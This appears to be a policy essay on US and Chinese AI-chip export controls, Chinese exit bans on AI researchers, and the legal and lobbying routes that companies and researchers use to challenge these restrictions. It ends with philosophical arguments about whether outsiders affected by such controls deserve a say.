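A delay can be harder to challenge than a denial. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*, the agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. It called this expeditious because the benchmark is 90 days. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites the same average as a sign of decline because the average was 38 days in 2023.

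The average also leaves out applications that BIS has not finished, so it looks good if BIS approves easy cases in a month and leaves hard ones pending. That seems to be part of what happened. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that had been pending for one to two years, though 56 percent of companies said comparable ones used to take one to three months. Only 30 percent thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. These companies do business with China, so their cases are probably harder than most exporters'.

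Sales to allies slowed too. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports industry data showing that chip licenses for countries such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Most exporters could expect approval if they could wait, since BIS had approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023.

Staffing is one likely cause of the delays. According to the Senate letter, the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. GAO, the government's auditor, found that BIS grew from 403 to 585 funded positions between 2013 and 2024 but had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

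While an application is pending, the distributor has no decision to appeal. Companies can normally sue a federal agency for unreasonable delay, but Congress exempted BIS from the law that allows such suits.

### Getting off the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who is on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, whose other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

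These voting rules make the Megaspeed dispute harder to understand. The three members that Bessent said favored a listing would have had three of five votes if Treasury counted, and two of four if it did not. There is no public record of a vote, and as Bessent's remark about the pen implies, a majority may achieve little unless the chair's department acts. Curi and Caputo report that Commerce had added nobody to the list in more than a year.

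A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it from the list. Usually the company can respond only to the brief reasons given in a public notice, for instance that it acquired American items to support China's military modernization. The committee can rely on classified evidence that the company never sees. If the committee refuses, its decision is final, and the company can't appeal even to the Under Secretary. BIS does not appear to publish how many requests succeed.

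Some organizations do get removed from the Entity List. In October 2024 BIS removed Sandvine, a Canadian network-technology company, eight months after listing it for helping governments censor and monitor the internet. Sandvine had changed its leadership and begun leaving dozens of undemocratic countries. In November 2023 BIS removed a Chinese police laboratory when Beijing agreed to cooperate against fentanyl. That removal resulted more from diplomacy than from any argument about the evidence, and an ordinary AI start-up has nothing comparable to offer.

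### Going to court

A company can still sue on the ground that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the Act, but both claims are difficult to win. Esquel, a Hong Kong garment maker, argued that BIS had no authority to list its Xinjiang subsidiary over alleged forced labor. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Because Esquel could not rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, it had to show an extreme and nearly undeniable error.

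Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, had much more success challenging the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has no such exemption. In March 2021 a judge reviewed the Pentagon's evidence, which included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI, and found it far too weak. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later. Alibaba can ask for the same kind of review in its current suit against the Pentagon.

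Foreign companies operating abroad also generally have no rights under the American Constitution on which to base a challenge. American companies do, but they may be reluctant to sue BIS when they may need its goodwill for the next license. Nvidia, for example, agreed to give up 15 percent of its H20 revenue, even though it had a respectable argument against paying because the 2018 Act forbids the government to charge a fee for a license application.

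*Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, concludes that companies are unlikely to challenge the foreign direct product rule and unlikely to win if they do. The comment describes this as worrying because the rule keeps expanding.

When BIS controls what researchers publish, they may have a stronger constitutional claim than chip sellers do. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that stopped him from posting an encryption program. Judges ruled for Bernstein on free-speech grounds. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules. A similar suit could protect someone who wants to publish a model's weights, if courts treat weights as speech. It would not help a student refused a visa, because American courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal.

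### China's case at the World Trade Organization

Governments can challenge the controls under trade law. In December 2022 China opened case DS615 at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that the American chip controls broke the rules against restricting exports and treating one member worse than others. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for a trade dispute. More than two years later, China had not asked for a panel to hear the case.

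The main legal issue would be Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States interprets this as leaving the whole decision to the member. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine disagreed, ruling that it could examine for itself whether an emergency existed. In December 2022 another panel rejected the US argument that Article XXI justified its steel and aluminum tariffs.

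The chip controls are more closely connected to weapons than steel tariffs are, so the United States might win even on the panels' reading. If it lost, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. The appeal would keep the ruling from becoming binding.

Through trade talks, China got the affiliates rule suspended within about six weeks, a result no company could have obtained from BIS or a court.

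### Challenging a Chinese exit ban

Chinese law also calls for the State Council to publish draft regulations for public comment, usually for at least 30 days, unless it decides not to. It is unclear whether it published a draft of the 2026 exit and entry regulation. The travel approvals for leading AI researchers have no published text that anyone could comment on.

China's immigration agency told the Global Times that the regulation makes enforcement fairer and strengthens the protection of rights. On paper, an engineer under an exit ban has remedies. She can generally apply for administrative reconsideration within 60 days of learning of the ban. If a ministry imposed the ban, that same ministry reviews it, and if she loses, she can sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. She can also generally go directly to court within six months, and an intermediate court would hear a case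 against a ministry.

In practice, a researcher barred from leaving China may not know whom to sue, because a ministry can withhold its written reasons on security grounds. Chinese courts also can't hear challenges to "acts of state" in areas such as defense and foreign affairs, and a ministry might argue that a technology ban is one. The courts answer to the Communist Party, so a judge is unlikely to overrule a ministry on what endangers national security. Safeguard Defenders, which counts exit bans, has described people who had almost no effective way to appeal.

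An engineer subject only to the unpublished approvals may have no formal decision to challenge if an official never answers her request to attend a conference in Singapore. The distributor whose license application stays pending is in a similar position, but the engineer is in some ways worse off, because the distributor loses a sale while she is unable to leave the country.

### Bills that would give Congress a say

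Members of Congress want more control over chip licenses. The Associated Press describes Senate proposals to let Congress review licenses for advanced AI chips going to China, track where chips go, and press allies to match American controls. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three bills the House added to its defense bill in December 2026, would treat large chip sales somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before issuing a license, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The provision is not yet law because the House and Senate must still agree on a final defense bill and the president must sign it.

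Congress's power to block a sale would be limited, because the president could veto the resolution and an override would need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution. The notice might matter more, since Congress and the public now often learn about licenses from the press or Nvidia's financial reports.

A more modest proposal would help with delays by requiring Commerce to report to Congress on license processing every quarter. Meeks (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drafted it as an amendment in June 2026. If the reports included the age of pending applications, BIS could no longer improve its average processing time by leaving difficult cases undecided.

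## Whose interests have shaped the controls, and who is owed a say?

Companies and governments have got several of these restrictions suspended or withdrawn, often by dealing directly with the White House, while foreign researchers have mostly relied on others to object for them.

| Restriction | Who objected | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip and cloud companies, governments | Public statements, direct talks | BIS shelved it after four months |
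| License requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Nvidia | Meetings with the president and officials | Government promised licenses after three months |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Chinese government | Trade talks | BIS suspended it after about six weeks |
| $100,000 visa fee, September 2025 | States, employers, unions | Lawsuits | A judge struck it down after nearly nine months |
| NeurIPS limits on papers, March 2026 | Researchers, Chinese scientific bodies | Boycott | Organizers withdrew them after four days |
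| Proclamation 10043, May 2020 | Students, universities | Letters, complaints | Still in force |
| China's travel approvals, 2026 | Nobody in public | None | Agencies reportedly extended them to relatives |

The table doesn't prove that the objections caused the changes, since a new administration often wants to drop its predecessor's rules anyway. But unlike a student who has been refused a visa, most of the objectors who succeeded quickly could withhold something the other side wanted, such as investment, trade concessions or conference papers.

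### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that advanced models could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also wanted companies it trusted to spread the benefits of AI abroad, so it sorted countries into three tiers:

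- **Top:** the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes these as "lower-risk destinations", and companies based there could get chips fairly freely.
- **Middle:** most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Singapore and Malaysia. BIS would presume approval of license applications up to a cap for each country, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025).
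- **Bottom:** China, Russia and the other countries in Group D:5, plus Macau, where BIS would presume denial.

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 GB300s. A deal the size of Tencent's planned lease in Indonesia would have used almost half of a country's three-year allowance.

A company could avoid the national cap by becoming a "validated end user". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), such a company would get its own allowance, separate from its host country's. It had to meet standards for ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. Companies from the middle tier could apply for this status country by country, while those from the top tier could get a version that covered many countries. The owner of the chips had to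 apply, so a landlord in Johor who rented out only space and electricity could not get the status on a tenant's behalf.

On the day the rule was released, Nvidia called it misguided and said it had been drafted in secret. Microsoft argued in February that the caps would drive middle-tier countries to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected because the rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, and Poland's government also complained. Anthropic supported the rule, asking BIS to keep the tiers and reduce the number of chips a buyer could get without a license.

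On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The objectors had made both points, and Morrison Foerster says the decision came amid protests from industry and allies.

The formal comments probably mattered less. The Bureau of Industry and Security had only 67 on its docket in mid-May, and it didn't wait for the comment period to end. President Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, beginning a trip on which he announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries had been in the middle tier.

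BIS took another 18 months to repeal the rule formally. Countries that had shared the middle tier are now treated differently. Buyers in Poland and Switzerland can generally get chips without a license, while Malaysia and Singapore are among the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026.

### Lobbying for and against sales to China

In early April 2025, the White House dropped planned curbs on the H20 after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). The government imposed the license requirement anyway later that month. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses, as S&P Global reports. Huang had met Trump shortly before. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, protested in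 a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but the government still granted the licenses.

Opponents of the sales also turned to Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reports that supporters presented it as a way to relieve domestic shortages. Anthropic lobbied on the bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and Amazon and Microsoft reportedly backed it. All three companies need many chips, so they stood to gain from being served first.

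Lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes the omission as a major victory for Nvidia. Within a week, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Still, the bill's supporters got part of what they wanted a month later, when BIS required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

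It is hard to say how much either side spent. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run an effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve sales to China. Teter worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) found that Nvidia's own team had reported $4.97 million for 2025. Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total.

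Anthropic, which favors tighter chip controls, has recently spent more on lobbying than Nvidia. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures add up to only $4.4 million, so the two counts must use different methods.

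None of these totals show how much went on export controls, because companies don't have to divide their lobbying costs by subject. The totals are also a poor measure of access. Lobbying reports don't list contact such as a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, and CBS's sources said that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and the company's models went offline while it tried to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Part of its lobbying since then may therefore have been in its own defense. Anthropic says it supports chip controls for national security reasons, but it also competes with the Chinese developers the controls restrict.

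Scandal may have contributed more than lobbying to the November 2026 rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the affair that led to Huang's resignation. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that he said China had exploited for years. According to Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, Huang returned 11 days after resigning and has since faced questions in Congress about export controls.

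Chinese companies can also pay to lobby in Washington. ByteDance is one of eight technology companies that together spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*.

### The conference that nearly shut out Chinese companies

Researchers won their quickest victory against a conference, NeurIPS. On March 23, 2026, its organizers published a handbook that linked to a broad American sanctions database and indicated that institutions listed there, including Huawei and the Chinese AI company SenseTime, could not submit papers.

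Until then, NeurIPS had excluded only organizations on the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers, as Baptista reported for Reuters. The larger database also covers companies under much narrower restrictions. For example, Americans may not buy shares in some of them, but that doesn't affect whether a conference can review their papers.

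Senior researchers resigned from roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged people to disengage from it unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, protested by refusing to review papers.

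On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchanges (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). NeurIPS reversed itself later that day, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers and saying it had never meant to go beyond what the law required (NeurIPS, 2026). The boycott probably hastened the correction, though the organizers might have noticed the mistake without it.

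CAST had defended Chinese researchers' access to NeurIPS, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that CAST kept its policy of not counting papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work. One former NeurIPS area chair said that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

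Researchers at institutions on the Treasury list still can't submit papers. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organizers should at least say whether they had asked the government for exemptions. Such a request might have some chance, since in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

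### Who speaks for foreign researchers?

Universities have probably done the most for researchers outside the United States. The Association of American Universities sued over the $100,000 visa fee, and a Cornell official complained to the secretary of state about visa refusals under Proclamation 10043. Universities want foreign students' tuition and labor, so their interests usually match the students'. But they have less reason to fight for someone they can easily replace.

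The fee shows how much depends on such allies. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that twenty states won the ruling that struck it down. The plaintiffs in the later California case included employers, religious groups and unions, some of which represent university researchers. An engineer in Bangalore who had lost a job offer benefited from both rulings, but only because people in the United States had their own reasons to sue.

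Asian American groups have concentrated on scientists who are already in the country. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which commissioned the survey of Chinese-descent scientists, campaigned against the China Initiative with civil-rights organizations. In 2021, 177 Stanford professors asked the Justice Department to end the program. The department ended it in 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias. Many of the people these groups represent can vote, testify before Congress or speak to a reporter without risking a visa.

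No comparable group represents a 21-year-old in Beijing who decides not to apply to American universities, or a small company in Thailand that gives up on buying a server. The engineers whose travel Beijing restricts may be the worst represented. CAST and China's official trade unions answer to the Communist Party, so they are unlikely to oppose a policy meant to protect national security. The engineers' employers have kept quiet in public, and the officials who decide on travel also have power over those employers.

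### Should everyone affected have a say?

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. He started from the problem that a democracy can't vote on who its voters are without first deciding who can take part in that vote. Most countries let history and territory decide, but Goodin thought affected interests were a better basis.

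The principle covers many people. Suppose BIS is choosing whether to add Malaysia or Vietnam to its list of risky destinations. If only people affected by the final decision may take part, BIS can't know whether to include Malaysians or Vietnamese until it has decided. Goodin concluded that everyone a decision might affect should be included, which for a powerful country could mean almost everyone in the world. Where that is impossible, he suggested that a country could limit its power over outsiders or compensate them.

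On Goodin's view, a Beihang graduate denied an American student visa and the owner of a data center in Johor should both have a say in American policy. If the United States won't give the data-center owner a say, it might owe him compensation for revenue he loses while waiting for a license, which could be millions of dollars. A DeepSeek engineer whom Beijing has refused permission to travel has a claim on both governments, since Beijing's worry about losing talent is partly a response to American competition.

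Giving a say to everyone the controls affect would include Chinese weapons laboratories, and a security policy can't work if its targets help write it. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake, but that would give a weapons laboratory a great deal of influence. It would be more plausible to count only interests that people are entitled to pursue, and to give outsiders a hearing instead of a vote. That would include the student's wish to study and the owner's wish to serve Malaysian banks, but not a smuggler's profits.

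### Is refusing entry a form of coercion?

Arash Abizadeh made a narrower argument in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He held that a state must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces, through institutions in which they can take part. A state's border rules coerce foreigners as well as citizens, because guards will use force against anyone who tries to cross without permission. Abizadeh concluded that no state has the right to set those rules alone.

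David Miller replied in 2010 that border controls generally prevent people from doing something without coercing them, because coercion means forcing someone into a particular course of action. If the United States refuses the Beihang graduate, she can still study in Beijing, Singapore or perhaps Toronto. Miller accepted that prevention needs some justification, but not that it gives outsiders a democratic right to help make the rules. The case would be different for a refugee with nowhere else to go.

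Abizadeh answered that a threat of force is coercive even if it removes only one option. That seems to fit the ordinary meaning of coercion, since a man who bars one road with a gun is coercing travelers even if other roads are open. Miller's distinction still matters for how much the state owes the person. The graduate has lost a valuable opportunity, but the United States has not taken control of her life. Miller later wrote in *Strangers in Our Midst* that states should give relevant reasons to the immigrants they turn away, so the secrecy around Proclamation 10043 is hard to defend even on his view.

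The data-center owner fits Miller's account less well. If American companies declined to sell him chips, he could look for other suppliers. But BIS also tells him what he may do with H100s he already owns. He could face penalties for transferring them to another Malaysian company without a license, and he has no vote in the country that would impose them. The United States can reply that he bought American technology knowing it came with rules, though that reply is weaker for chips he bought before BIS imposed the new requirement.

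His alternatives are also limited. When BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The US government has therefore both restricted his access to Nvidia's chips and discouraged him from buying the main substitute.

The engineer is the easiest of the three cases for both philosophers. On Abizadeh's view, he is entitled to a justification because Beijing is using its power to keep one of its own citizens inside the country. Miller's point about other options does little to support Beijing, because an order not to leave China rules out every other country.

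### May a country keep its experts?

International law treats leaving a country differently from entering one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but no general right to enter another. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes the right to leave binding on its parties, though they may restrict it by law where necessary for national security and a few other purposes. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

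The UN committee that interprets the covenant has said that any restriction must be proportionate, and that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in 2006 in the case of a man who had worked for a Russian aerospace design company and could not get a passport for foreign travel. The court pointed out that he could have passed on secrets without leaving Russia. The ruling doesn't bind China, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to an AI engineer with an internet connection. A travel ban is better at stopping the engineer from taking a job with a competitor in California, which is a different aim from protecting secrets.

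Gillian Brock and Michael Blake debated the morality of restricting emigration in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). Brock defended some limits, mainly with doctors and nurses from poor countries in mind. She argued that if a legitimate government has paid for their training and people will suffer without them, it may require a short period of service or tax them after they leave. She also argued that it should tell them about these conditions before they begin training.

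Blake rejected compulsory service. In his view, a state may coerce people because they live under its institutions, and someone who emigrates is asking to end that relationship. The state can't force her to continue it for other people's benefit, even if its needs are serious.

Brock's argument gives Beijing much less support than it might seem to. China is not a poor country losing its only doctors, and a company's competitive position in AI is not a basic need like health care. Nobody told the DeepSeek engineer before he studied computer science that he might lose his freedom to travel if he succeeded, and the reported approval requirement has no known end date. Brock's defense of a short, announced period of service also doesn't easily extend to restrictions on an engineer's spouse and children.

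Brock might let China ask the refused student for a year or two of work in return for a cheap public education, if it had told her so when she enrolled. Blake would object to that, but he has argued elsewhere that countries may often exclude newcomers, because admitting them gives residents new obligations. He could therefore condemn China's ban and still accept the United States' right to refuse her, as long as it did not discriminate unfairly. Neither philosopher's argument applies much to the data-center owner, since he is free to leave Malaysia and only his chips are controlled.

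### What a say could mean in practice

No government is likely to let foreigners vote on its export controls. Consultation, published criteria, time limits and independent appeals are more modest measures, and someone who agrees with Miller could support most of them.

Consultation before a rule takes effect would help the data-center owner most. He could have told BIS how long a license delay would keep his building empty, and Malaysia's government could have proposed its own checks on shipments. Where BIS fears stockpiling, it could consult allied governments in confidence, and otherwise it could publish a draft. But the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that an open comment period alone changes little, because companies with access to the White House can make their case without one, so BIS would also have to answer the main objections in writing.

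The government can't consult everyone who might apply for a visa, so somebody would have to represent them. Universities and scientific societies are the natural candidates, and giving them a seat on BIS's advisory committees would be an easy first step. Those committees deal with technology, not visas, so the State Department would need a similar body. The representatives should include people who work with foreign students every day, since a university's president may worry more about federal grants than about those students.

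Published criteria would help the student more. If the State Department listed the institutions covered by Proclamation 10043, much as Britain lists the subjects it screens, she could avoid spending a year on hopeless applications. China might get around a list, so there is reason to keep some flexibility for future cases, but a graduate can't evade it by changing where she has already studied.

The data-center owner needs criteria he can meet. The AI Diffusion Rule was better in this respect because it set security standards that a foreign company could meet to earn easier treatment. BIS could extend the November rule's exclusion for American companies to any company that passes regular inspections, though it would need enough inspectors to make the inspections credible.

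Time limits matter most to the engineer. If his trips were approved automatically unless an agency refused within ten working days, the agency could no longer stop him from traveling by doing nothing. Every exit ban should also end on a fixed date unless an official justifies a new one. Automatic approval would be riskier for chips, because BIS can't easily recall a shipment. When a license decision is overdue, the application could instead go to a more senior official, and the applicant could receive a written explanation.

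An independent appeal is the hardest of these reforms to combine with secret evidence, but other institutions have tried. Since 2009 a UN ombudsperson has reviewed removal requests from people on the Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list, and dozens have been removed. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless every member of the sanctions committee disagrees or the Security Council takes up the case. On the Entity List, a single department can block a removal. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, who can challenge secret evidence on a person's behalf but can't freely discuss it with that person.

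An appeal would not guarantee the student a visa. Canada lets applicants abroad ask a court to review a refusal, and in 2023 its Federal Court heard the case of a Beihang graduate whom an officer had barred from starting a doctorate at the University of Waterloo. The court upheld the refusal, finding it reasonable to worry that China might press him into spying. But he learned the government's reasons and could argue against them before a judge. The United States does not offer the student this, and China may not offer it to the engineer.
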